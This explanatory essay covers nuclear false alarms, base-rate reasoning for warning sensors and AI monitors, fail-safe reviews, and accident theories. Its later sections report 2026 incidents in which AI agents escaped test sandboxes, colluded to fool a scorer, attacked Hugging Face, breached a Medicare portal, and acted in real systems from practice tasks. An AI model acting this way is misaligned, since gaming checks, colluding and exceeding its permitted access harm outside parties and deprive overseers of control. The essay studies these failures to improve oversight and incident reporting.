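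A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. To keep its lines open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip had begun replacing some of the zeros with 2s, and nobody at NORAD could see the outgoing messages.

All the command posts rejected the warning within minutes. Staff checked NORAD's figures against data sent directly from the sensors, a safeguard built into the system. They had to use judgement to notice that the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and that different posts were getting different numbers. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the threat assessment conference had already triggered its preparations.

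Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, which set off the alarm again. It then removed the missile counts from the filler message and added a display of its outgoing messages. GAO, Congress's auditor, thought the changes should prevent a repeat. Gates writes that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. saying that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he was told that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates the call to November 1979, but the hour fits the June alarm better.

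Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had brought the United States nowhere near nuclear war. Scott Sagan was less confident, because officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarm had come during a crisis or at the same time as a Soviet missile test. Such a test could plausibly have coincided with the alarm. Eleven weeks before the chip failed, a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles had led to a threat assessment conference because one missile seemed to be on an unusual path.

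On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely detected five incoming American Minuteman missiles because sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered their infrared detectors. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. According to a summary in RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, the political scientist Nathan Orlando writes that procedure required Petrov to report an attack, and that his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch. The claim about his superiors is a guess, since they might have waited for the ground radars, which would have found nothing.

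Petrov's case still depended more on one person's judgement than the other three did. He also reached his conclusion by assuming that an American attack would not begin with only a few missiles. If the Americans had planned to begin that way, with missiles aimed at Soviet leaders, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack.

The 1995 alarm began on 25 January, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews, who saw what might have been a missile from an American submarine. The alert reached President Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Several minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The radar and the planned check of following the object's path had both worked, but the system for passing on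 the notice had failed. Specialists disagree about how serious the alarm was, and Russian leaders had little reason to expect an attack that year.

### How much one alarm proves

In October 1960, a new radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, according to Orlando. The radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway. Even when a sensor is right 999 times in 1,000, nearly all its alarms can be false, because attacks are much rarer than errors.

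Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the chance, before the alarm, that an attack is under way, d is the chance that the sensor detects an attack, and f is the chance that it gives an alarm when there is no attack. As an invented example, let p be one in a million, f one in a thousand, and d equal to 1, so that the sensor never misses an attack. In a billion occasions, there would be 1,000 attacks and about a million false alarms, so the chance that any one alarm signals an attack is only about 0.1 per cent.

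A second, independent sensor would confirm all 1,000 attacks but repeat only about 1,000 of the million false alarms. If both sensors give the alarm, the chance of an attack is about 50 per cent. The table also includes a crisis in which the chance of an attack, before any alarm, is one in a thousand. In the last row, the second sensor would detect 99 out of 100 real attacks.

| What the sensors report | Chance of attack in peacetime | Chance of attack in a crisis |
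|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Alarms from both sensors | 50% | 99.9% |
| An alarm from the first, nothing from the second | 0.001% | 1% |

The last row is close to what officers faced in 1979 and 1980. In the crisis column, the same single alarm is 500 times more likely to be real than in peacetime, which quantifies Sagan's worry. Officers can't look up the chance of an attack beforehand, so they have to judge it from the news. In 1960, one officer reportedly asked where Khrushchev was. The Soviet leader was in New York, which made an attack on North America unlikely.

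The 50 per cent figure also depends on the sensors failing independently. If a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the second, agreement between them in peacetime raises the probability that an attack is real to only about 1 per cent. Test data in a computer that combines data from all the sensors can cause such shared false alarms.

### Minutes as a safeguard

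In all four cases, the officers needed a few minutes to compare the alarm with other evidence. Strategic Air Command used the time well in one respect, by starting its bombers' engines before anyone knew whether the alarm was real. That step is quick and easy to reverse, and even a bomber in the air can turn back. The danger was that Soviet officers might notice the alert, mistake it for the start of an attack, and respond with one of their own. When journalists raised this possibility in 1980, a Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

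In the late 1970s, American war plans came to include launching land-based missiles while an attack was still on its way. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, thought this weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. If leaders have to decide before the first warhead lands, they have only the few minutes after detection to catch an error. If the error takes ten minutes to find, they may already have launched missiles that cannot be recalled.

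Supporters of readiness argue that it deters attack. Missile silos don't move, and an enemy that thought it could destroy them and the national leadership in one blow might be tempted to try, especially in a crisis. It has much less to gain if the missiles can launch before its warheads arrive. So readiness makes a deliberate attack less likely but a mistaken one more likely, and the disagreement over it is mostly about which danger is greater.

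The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", because it worried about losing its leaders. If contact with the leadership was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the missile force. Orlando reports that some experts now want an AI version, because retaliation would be certain even if the command system failed. A leader who is sure of retaliation does have less reason to launch on a warning. But an AI version could start a war by mistake, with fewer people able to stop it.

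Submarines offer a safer way to gain time, because an enemy can't easily find them and they can retaliate hours or days later. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that a country without silo-based missiles would not need to launch them on warning. It also warns that AI and better sensors might one day make submarines easier to find, which would revive the pressure to fire first. For now, countries with missile submarines at sea have less reason to launch quickly than countries without them.

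### Monitors that watch AI agents

Companies that use automated monitors to watch AI agents have the same base-rate problem, with far more alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and its monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. The monitor will raise about 1,010 alarms a day, about 1,000 of them false. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 84 hours of work a day.

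Reviewers who find that 99 alarms in 100 are false will probably start dismissing them without checking. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of a similar "complacency" about false alerts after the 1979 alarm. If the company acts only when a second, independent monitor with the same error rates also flags the action, the number of alarms falls to about 11 a day, nearly all of them real. However, about twice as many harmful actions get through, one every five days instead of one every ten. The monitors' errors would also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve with similar models.

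AI developers have an advantage over missile crews, because they can respond to an alarm in a way that does little harm and can be reversed. Pausing an agent wastes some computing time, so it can be reasonable to pause on an alarm that is 99 per cent likely to be false, whereas nobody could justify launching a missile on such odds. If the pause is automatic, people can take their time deciding whether to restart the agent. Pausing works less well when stopping the agent is dangerous, for example if it is helping to run a power grid.

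### AI in nuclear warning

According to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), the Pentagon is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work than for nuclear operations. But some projects are closely related to nuclear warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes plans by the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, for software that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence data to identify threats. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. AI might also compare a launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect that a sensor is failing.

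Software of this kind might have helped in some of the historical cases. Even a simple program could have flagged the missile counts of June 1980 as nonsensical. The 1979 false alarm would have been harder for software to catch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the simulation for a real attack, because realistic test data contains everything a real attack would produce. Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that recognising a test requires information from outside the command system.

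This is slightly overstated. The officers in 1979 found the error by asking the radar sites, which were part of the warning system. An AI could have made the same check if it had its own line to each site, but not if it received its data from NORAD's computers. A system meant to give leaders a single, clear picture may well be built the second way.

Officers might also find it harder to reject a warning from an AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, which is worst when people are short of time. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, worries especially about AI in ordinary intelligence systems, because leaders may not know that it has shaped what they see. The United States and other countries have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but a president whose only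 information is an AI's confident recommendation cannot test it. Petrov could reject his computer's report because he knew enough about missile attacks to find it odd.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a February 2026 roundtable where more than 60 specialists discussed these risks. The participants warned most consistently about speed. One panellist argued that responding slowly to a possible escalation can itself calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other contacts between people move more slowly and with more restraint. The military, however, tends to see speed as a benefit, and Shanahan quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling senators in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making".

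Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, as long as nobody responds by setting an earlier deadline. The gain is limited because, as Lin notes, physics constrains attack warning. No software can make a radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon. The Federation of American Scientists suggests testing analysis systems for false alarms under realistic conditions, with the people who will use them. Without such tests, it would be hard to check whether the probability of an accidental launch stays below a set cap.

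### Fail-safe reviews

Someone also has to examine the whole system, including the parts that belong to different commands. A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic study of how well a country's nuclear weapons and related systems guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet 'Fail-Safe Review' to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990) reported an early call for one by Senator Sam Nunn, who wanted the Pentagon to review its safeguards and President Bush to challenge the Soviet Union to do the same.

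Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the committee took briefings from outside experts, had people argue against its findings and recorded dissent. Its review led to the coded controls on American missile submarines. The committee also studied devices that would let the United States destroy its own missiles after launch, giving leaders a last chance to correct a mistake. An obvious objection is that an enemy who obtained the destruct code could use it too. Little is publicly known about what became of the idea, and much of the report is still classified.

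NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* notes that three decades passed without a similar study. Congress required a new one in its defence legislation for fiscal year 2022, and the Biden administration announced in October 2022 that it would commission the study. The mandate explicitly included the systems that warn of an attack.

On 17 September 2026, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) called for a new generation of fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state, in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. She argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but that AI may make both assumptions false. Few people understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations.

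A government can start such a review without waiting for its rivals. APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* points out that a review needs no negotiation, treaty or verification, whereas an agreement to limit military AI would be extremely hard to verify. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a secret review was any good, or whether anyone acted on it. Reviewers of an AI warning system could begin by checking whether test data can reach it, and whether the duty officer has a line to the sensors that does not run through the AI.

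## Why organisations with good safety records still have accidents

A fail-safe review helps only if an organisation can find its own weaknesses and is willing to correct them. Social scientists have argued since the 1980s about how far organisations that run dangerous technology can do this. According to normal accident theory, complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly will have serious accidents despite good management. High-reliability theorists argue that some organisations use redundancy, training, culture and learning to run hazardous systems almost without failure. American nuclear weapons became a test of the two theories because their safety record looked so good.

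### Complexity and tight coupling

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Other instruments led the operators to think that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Perrow thought that hardly anyone could have worked out what was happening in the time available, though many people blamed the operators.

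In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow traced such accidents to two conditions. Complex interaction means that parts of a system affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time, as when a leak from one machine drips onto another's wiring. Tight coupling means that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in, because the process has no slack and its steps cannot wait. A university is complex, but its mistakes can usually wait until someone sorts them out, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple enough to understand. Perrow placed nuclear power and nuclear weapons among the systems that meet both conditions, and thought people should give up both technologies. He called accidents in these systems normal because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

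The two conditions also call for opposite kinds of management, as *Machine Failing*, an article on military accidents, explains. In a tightly coupled system, small mishaps escalate quickly, so someone at the centre has to be in charge. In a complex system, only the people on the spot understand a fault well enough to fix it. Nuclear command has this problem too. American presidents gave some commanders advance permission to launch, whereas Soviet leaders, as Blair (2014) notes, refused to delegate and relied on deep bunkers and the Perimeter system. Each side reduced one danger by accepting another. Paul Bracken, a Yale political scientist quoted by the Council for a Livable World, thought the American and Soviet warning systems had become so tightly coupled that "a perturbation in one part can be amplified throughout the entire system".

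### Organisations that seldom fail

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley asked instead how some organisations handle dangerous technology every day and almost never have a serious accident. They spent long periods with air traffic controllers, the operators of an electricity grid, and the crews of American aircraft carriers. On a carrier, jets land within a minute or so of each other on a moving deck crowded with fuel, bombs and people. Many of the crew are barely twenty, and a large share leave every year.

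The researchers found a lot of redundancy. Several people watch each landing from different places and talk constantly, so one person's mistake rarely goes unnoticed. They also found that crews had a practical answer to Perrow's dilemma. The ship runs by rank in quiet periods, but when flying is intense, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Officers can allow this because constant training has given the crew the same priorities.

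Crews also learn from errors because they report them. Researchers in this tradition often tell of a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so officers sent airborne aircraft to land elsewhere until the crew found it. The next day, the sailor received a commendation at a ceremony on deck.

### What each theory predicts

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan derived predictions from each of the two theories and tested them against the history of American nuclear weapons, using formerly classified archives.

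| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Do leaders put safety first? | They can, and in the best organisations they do | Safety competes with readiness, budgets and careers |
| Do backups make a system safer? | Yes, enough unreliable parts can make a reliable whole | Backups add new interactions and can encourage risk-taking |
| Can training and culture prevent accidents? | Yes, well-trained crews make good decisions on their own | Crews cannot train for combinations nobody has imagined |
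| Do organisations learn from errors? | Yes, through trial and error and simulation | Fear of blame distorts reports, and secrecy restricts them |

Sagan considered the bomber and missile forces a hard test for normal accident theory because they had plenty of money, strict discipline and an obvious reason to be careful, and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. If the theory could explain events even there, it deserved to be taken seriously for other organisations. With no catastrophe to study, he had to look for close calls and ask what had stopped them from becoming catastrophes.

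### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Strategic Air Command went to its highest alert short of war. Sagan found that senior officials had known little or nothing about a series of incidents during the crisis.

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at a military command centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He fired at it and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake made the alarm sound the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed war had begun, and their planes were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his headlights, and stopped them.

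The next day, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California fired an intercontinental missile across the Pacific. They had planned the test before the crisis, but other missiles at the base now carried nuclear warheads, so Soviet observers might have mistaken the launch for an attack. In Montana, technicians were hurrying the first Minuteman missiles into service. Two launch centres had to agree before a missile could be fired, but only one was ready, so the technicians found a way around the rule. On 27 October, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia. The fighters that went to escort it home carried nuclear missiles because of the alert, and the pilots were physically able to fire them.

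On the morning of 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. It was too late to do anything but wait, and nothing exploded. An operator had been running a tape that simulated an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon.

Accounts of such incidents differ in detail, and a list of mishaps published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation follows Sagan's versions where sources disagree. Sagan thought the incidents supported normal accident theory. No planner would have imagined a scenario that combined a bear, a miswired alarm and nuclear-armed fighters. The alert was supposed to protect the country, but it also put more weapons in the air and gave people less time to correct a mistake.

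High-reliability theorists can answer that someone or something stopped every one of these incidents. The officer who drove onto the runway did what a carrier sailor does when he waves off a landing. But nobody had trained him to do it, and a minute later the fighters would have been in the air. Even then, war might not have followed, since the pilots would have found no enemy bombers to shoot at. The incidents show that the system kept producing errors nobody had expected, but they are much weaker evidence of how close any of those errors came to causing a war.

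### The bomber over Thule

In 1961, Strategic Air Command worried that if the missile-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, went silent, officers would not be able to tell whether Soviet missiles had destroyed it or a cable had broken. The command therefore added sensors near the base to report the flash of a nuclear explosion, and had a B-52 on airborne alert circle overhead so that its crew could check the station by eye.

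On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command lost contact with Thule, the other radar stations and NORAD's headquarters all at once. The lines were meant to be independent, but they ran through the same relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews across the country prepared to take off. The B-52 near Thule then reported that the base was intact, which suggested that an attack had not caused the failure.

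On 21 January 1968, the B-52 on this duty caught fire. According to *Command and Control*, an article in the magazine of the hi-fi company PS Audio, the navigator's rubber cushions had blocked a heating vent and started to burn. Thick smoke filled the cabin, the aircraft lost power, and the crew bailed out. The plane hit the ice seven miles west of the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium.

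Sagan asked what would have happened if the bomber had crashed into the radar station instead. The radar would have gone silent, and so would the bomber, whose crew was there to explain such a silence. If one of the bombs had also produced a nuclear yield, the flash sensors would have reported a nuclear explosion, and officers in Nebraska would have had three separate signs of a Soviet attack, all caused by a burning cushion. A man who worked in the building where the flash sensors' cables came ashore recalled, according to Wentworth, that the bomber narrowly missed it. The story is second-hand, but the aircraft certainly came down close to the base.

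Nobody seems to have considered this possibility when planning the flights. After the Palomares crash in 1966, Robert McNamara had tried to end airborne alert but settled for far fewer flights, and the command kept one of them over Thule. According to Sagan, the command did not tell civilian officials about that mission because it thought they had no need to know. The officials therefore could not ask whether the mission was worth the risk.

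### How a backup can add risk

A backup reduces the chance that nothing works when it is needed, but it is also one more thing that can go wrong. Suppose that each safeguard fails to do its job with probability p and causes the disaster itself with probability q. If the failures are independent, the total risk with n safeguards is roughly

P = pⁿ + nq

The table uses invented figures, with p at 1 in 100 and q at 1 in 10,000.

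| Number of safeguards | All of them fail, per million | One of them causes the disaster, per million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 | 300 | 301 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 400 | 400 |

The second safeguard removes almost all the risk, the third leaves it unchanged, and the fourth increases it. Common-cause failure would reduce the benefit further. Engineers can still add safeguards if they keep q, the risk each one introduces, very small, so a passive barrier in a warhead is a better backup than a bomber full of fuel.

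Backups also change how people behave. In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, Sagan describes "social shirking", in which each guard takes less care because other guards are watching. People may also use a backup as a reason to take more risk. In January 1986, NASA managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in unusually cold weather, partly because each joint in its booster rockets had a second rubber seal in case the first failed, but the cold affected both seals. *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a review in The Nation, finds the same pattern throughout the history of nuclear command, where ways of coping with one danger kept creating others.

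Redundancy can still be useful. The crew of the bomber over Thule may have calmed a serious false alarm in 1961, and officers at NORAD caught the later false alarms by comparing separate sources. But anyone who proposes a safeguard should have to explain how it could cause the accident it is meant to prevent.

### The reply to Sagan

Perrow was delighted with the book and wrote that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". But La Porte objected in a 1994 reply, "A Strawman Speaks Up", that the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organisations could prevent all accidents. The group had described how a few unusual organisations worked, and had said that the conditions were expensive and hard to maintain. He thought Sagan had assembled a more optimistic theory from several authors' work and then refuted it.

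This complaint is fair, but accepting it makes the theory less useful. If high reliability describes only organisations that already have excellent records, nobody can use the theory to predict whether a new organisation will have one. Both theories are also hard to disprove with a safety record. Perrow never said how soon an accident had to happen, so a supporter of normal accident theory can respond to forty safe years by saying that more time is needed. After an accident, a high-reliability theorist can decide that the organisation was never a high-reliability one.

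The organisations that the Berkeley group studied also had advantages that nuclear forces lacked. A carrier crew lands aircraft thousands of times a year and sees at once when something goes wrong, but nobody can practise a nuclear war this way. *Machine Failing* points out that much of the research covered operations in which safety did not have to compete with other goals. In a force that had to be ready to launch within minutes, safety always competed with readiness.

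In the passage that Milan reproduces, Sagan attributes the nuclear commands' problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence. The two theories are also closer in practice than the argument between them suggests. Most of the practices the Berkeley group admired would make a normal accident less likely, and Perrow's two conditions are a good guide to where those practices will fall short.

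### Mistakes made years earlier

*Machine Failing* argues that both theories start too late in a system's life. They concentrate on its operators, but contractors and procurement officials may have built in the cause of an accident years earlier.

On 3 July 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them as an attacker would. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing, but the display did not show the rate of change. Operators had to work it out in their heads or on paper by comparing altitudes from different moments. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used similar equipment in the Vietnam War, had argued unsuccessfully in the mid-1970s for showing the rate of change on the display. The Navy had reviewed the written specification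 in a single meeting of a few hours.

In 1991, a Patriot air defence battery failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Its clock lost precision if the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction, but had not hurried to deliver it because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. This was hardly a normal accident in Perrow's sense, since the specialists understood the cause beforehand. More training would not have helped much either, because the crews did not know about the problem.

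The article blames the "waterfall" model of development, in which contractors settle the requirements first and let users try the system only near the end, when changes are expensive. Its cases are persuasive, but they all come from one country's armed forces, and the article acknowledges that each accident had several causes. One of the pilots whom Patriot missiles shot down in 2003 was the victim of a false radar track, and that case does fit Perrow's theory fairly well. The argument also applies better to software than to warheads. The article accepts that building hardware in fixed stages can work, because hardware tends to fail more predictably.

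### Why lessons did not spread

An organisation can learn only from accidents that its members hear about. In *Command and Control* (2013), Eric Schlosser argues that secrecy kept weapon designers from learning what happened to their weapons in the field, and crews from learning about flaws in the designs. The armed services also had a political reason to say little, because they expected the public to blame them for any nuclear accident.

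Some problems were reported despite the secrecy, but fewer people saw the reports. Radar operators at Moorestown discovered in 1962 that test data could be mistaken for a real attack, and officers at NORAD had to discover this again in 1979.

Even when investigators wrote a full report, they tended to look for someone to blame. In the 153-page official report on the *Vincennes*, *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to the ship's captain and none to RCA, which developed the combat system. The boards that investigate military accidents usually consist of officers from the operating side, who may not want to accuse senior procurement officials.

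Blame also makes people slower to report mistakes. In Schlosser's account of the 1980 Damascus missile explosion, the repairman who had dropped the wrench socket told the control centre about the cloud of vapour before he mentioned the socket. The Air Force later disciplined him, which gave anyone else on a missile crew who dropped something a good reason not to report it. The sailor on the *Carl Vinson* had also lost a tool in a dangerous place, but his officers thanked him for saying so.

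Some accidents did change practice, but the reaction seems to have depended on who could see an accident as much as on how dangerous it was. The government began retiring the old Titan II missile within two years of Damascus. Airborne alert ended after the Thule crash, which, as Arms Control Wonk (2013) points out, was seven years after Goldsboro. Goldsboro was probably the closer call, but it happened on American soil, where the Air Force could keep the details secret. The accidents at Palomares and Thule left plutonium in allied countries, where foreign governments and journalists could see the clean-up. By the time of Thule, missiles had also made the airborne bombers less important, so they were easier to give up.

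### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Over several days, the agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

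The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research. They found that some of the test tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already knew how to produce correct answers, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, a check OpenAI had apparently never built.

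The attack followed several warnings. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in May an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to the board, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage of the package store. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. They rebuilt the store, and the agents soon used it to communicate again.

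On 19 July, agents also broke into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including some that belonged to its security monitoring tool. As at Thule, a safeguard had added a risk, because a monitoring tool needs access to the systems it monitors and an intruder can steal that access.

OpenAI had publicly accepted responsibility by 21 July, and it published a technical report on 26 August, the same day as the independent report. The independent investigators had six days in its offices. OpenAI limited them to events up to 13 July, so they did not examine the later break-in at OpenAI itself. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued that the break-in probably mattered more, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the independent report, although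 the investigators say they noted anything important that it removed. In a footnote, they acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some decisions about wording and redaction. Nuclear investigators who depended on a military command's goodwill would face a similar problem.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators as admitting that if that model had lied in its analysis, "we are not confident we would have detected it". They saw no sign that it had. The more ordinary problem was that the analysing models accepted the agents' own explanations too readily.

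### The Medicare intrusion

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and hardly anyone knew. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in late November. On 19 June, the agent was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records.

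OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after searching through billions of past runs. The company took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It sent an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not notice it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

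OpenAI handled the two incidents very differently. The simplest explanation is that Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and could say so, while the Australian agency did not know, so OpenAI could choose when to tell it. This resembles the difference between Thule and Goldsboro. Some of the delay may have been innocent, since OpenAI had to go through a vast number of records and check what it found, but a month is a long time to leave a government website open to an attack already in those records.

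### Which theory fits?

The attack on Hugging Face resembles a normal accident in some ways. Impossible tasks, a shared package store and a mistaken belief about a scorer were each fairly harmless, but together they produced a coordinated attack that nobody had planned. Some agents refused to take part, but others carried on in their place. If each of 700 agents independently had a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would refuse would still be less than one in 1,000.

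Tight coupling fits much less well, because Perrow's theory is about systems in which people have no time to understand what is going on, and OpenAI had plenty of time. The earliest warning came about six weeks before the attack, and the agents took about three days to get from their first messages to the attack. Staff could have stopped the test at any point without losing much.

High-reliability theory better explains what was missing. Like the sailor on the carrier deck, the on-call staff had the authority to stop the test, but they had not learned to see agents talking to each other as a reason to use it. The people who knew about the message board and the people who repaired the package store did not share what they knew. These are ordinary communication failures that a company can fix. OpenAI says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though it adds that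 this is clear only in hindsight. That caution is reasonable, because it is hard to say how badly the staff judged this alert without knowing how many others they received that month.

Part of the cause also predated the July test, as *Machine Failing* would suggest. Sabin reports that in an earlier training run, agents learned to probe their surroundings when their normal tools failed, and sometimes received a reward for it. Training had therefore already encouraged the behaviour that caused the trouble. More alert on-call staff would have contained that behaviour without removing it.

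So the more hopeful theory best explains July 2026, but this may not last. People could have stopped the agents because the attack unfolded over days. If agents become faster, or if companies let them run systems that cannot be paused, AI will become more like Perrow's nuclear plants. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that she was not sure there would be another warning "before it's too late". Engadget took a calmer view, noting that the agents were in a test with unusually few protections. Both may be right, since better protections in the next test will not remove the agents' abilities.

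### Reporting rules for AI incidents

Before the attack on Hugging Face, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Publicity then prompted other companies to check their own records, and *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. This is the most encouraging contrast with nuclear history, in which one command's accident seldom led another to check its records.

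More cases came out in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay. Neither incident did much harm, but in both an agent left a practice environment for a real one, as the Hugging Face attackers had.

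The White House responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and assigned a Pentagon official to design a process. In mid-October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that for the first time defines what to report. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits set by its operator, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agents' unauthorised use of the internet in May would probably have counted as a control incident in its own right, well before they reached Hugging Face. The agencies also ask companies to preserve evidence, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before they restart a system.

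Binding rules cover less. California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that state officials did not think the attack on Hugging Face met the threshold. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, says those rules may not apply to the internal research model that did most of the damage. Tam, in *United States*, writes that New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and that several bills in Congress would make reporting mandatory, but none had passed by late November.

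Australia's government responded fastest to the Medicare intrusion. On 10 November, it announced that it would require frontier AI companies to report incidents rapidly and to allow independent evaluation of their models, with a new regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law yet and the announcement does not settle which companies or incidents the rules would cover. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

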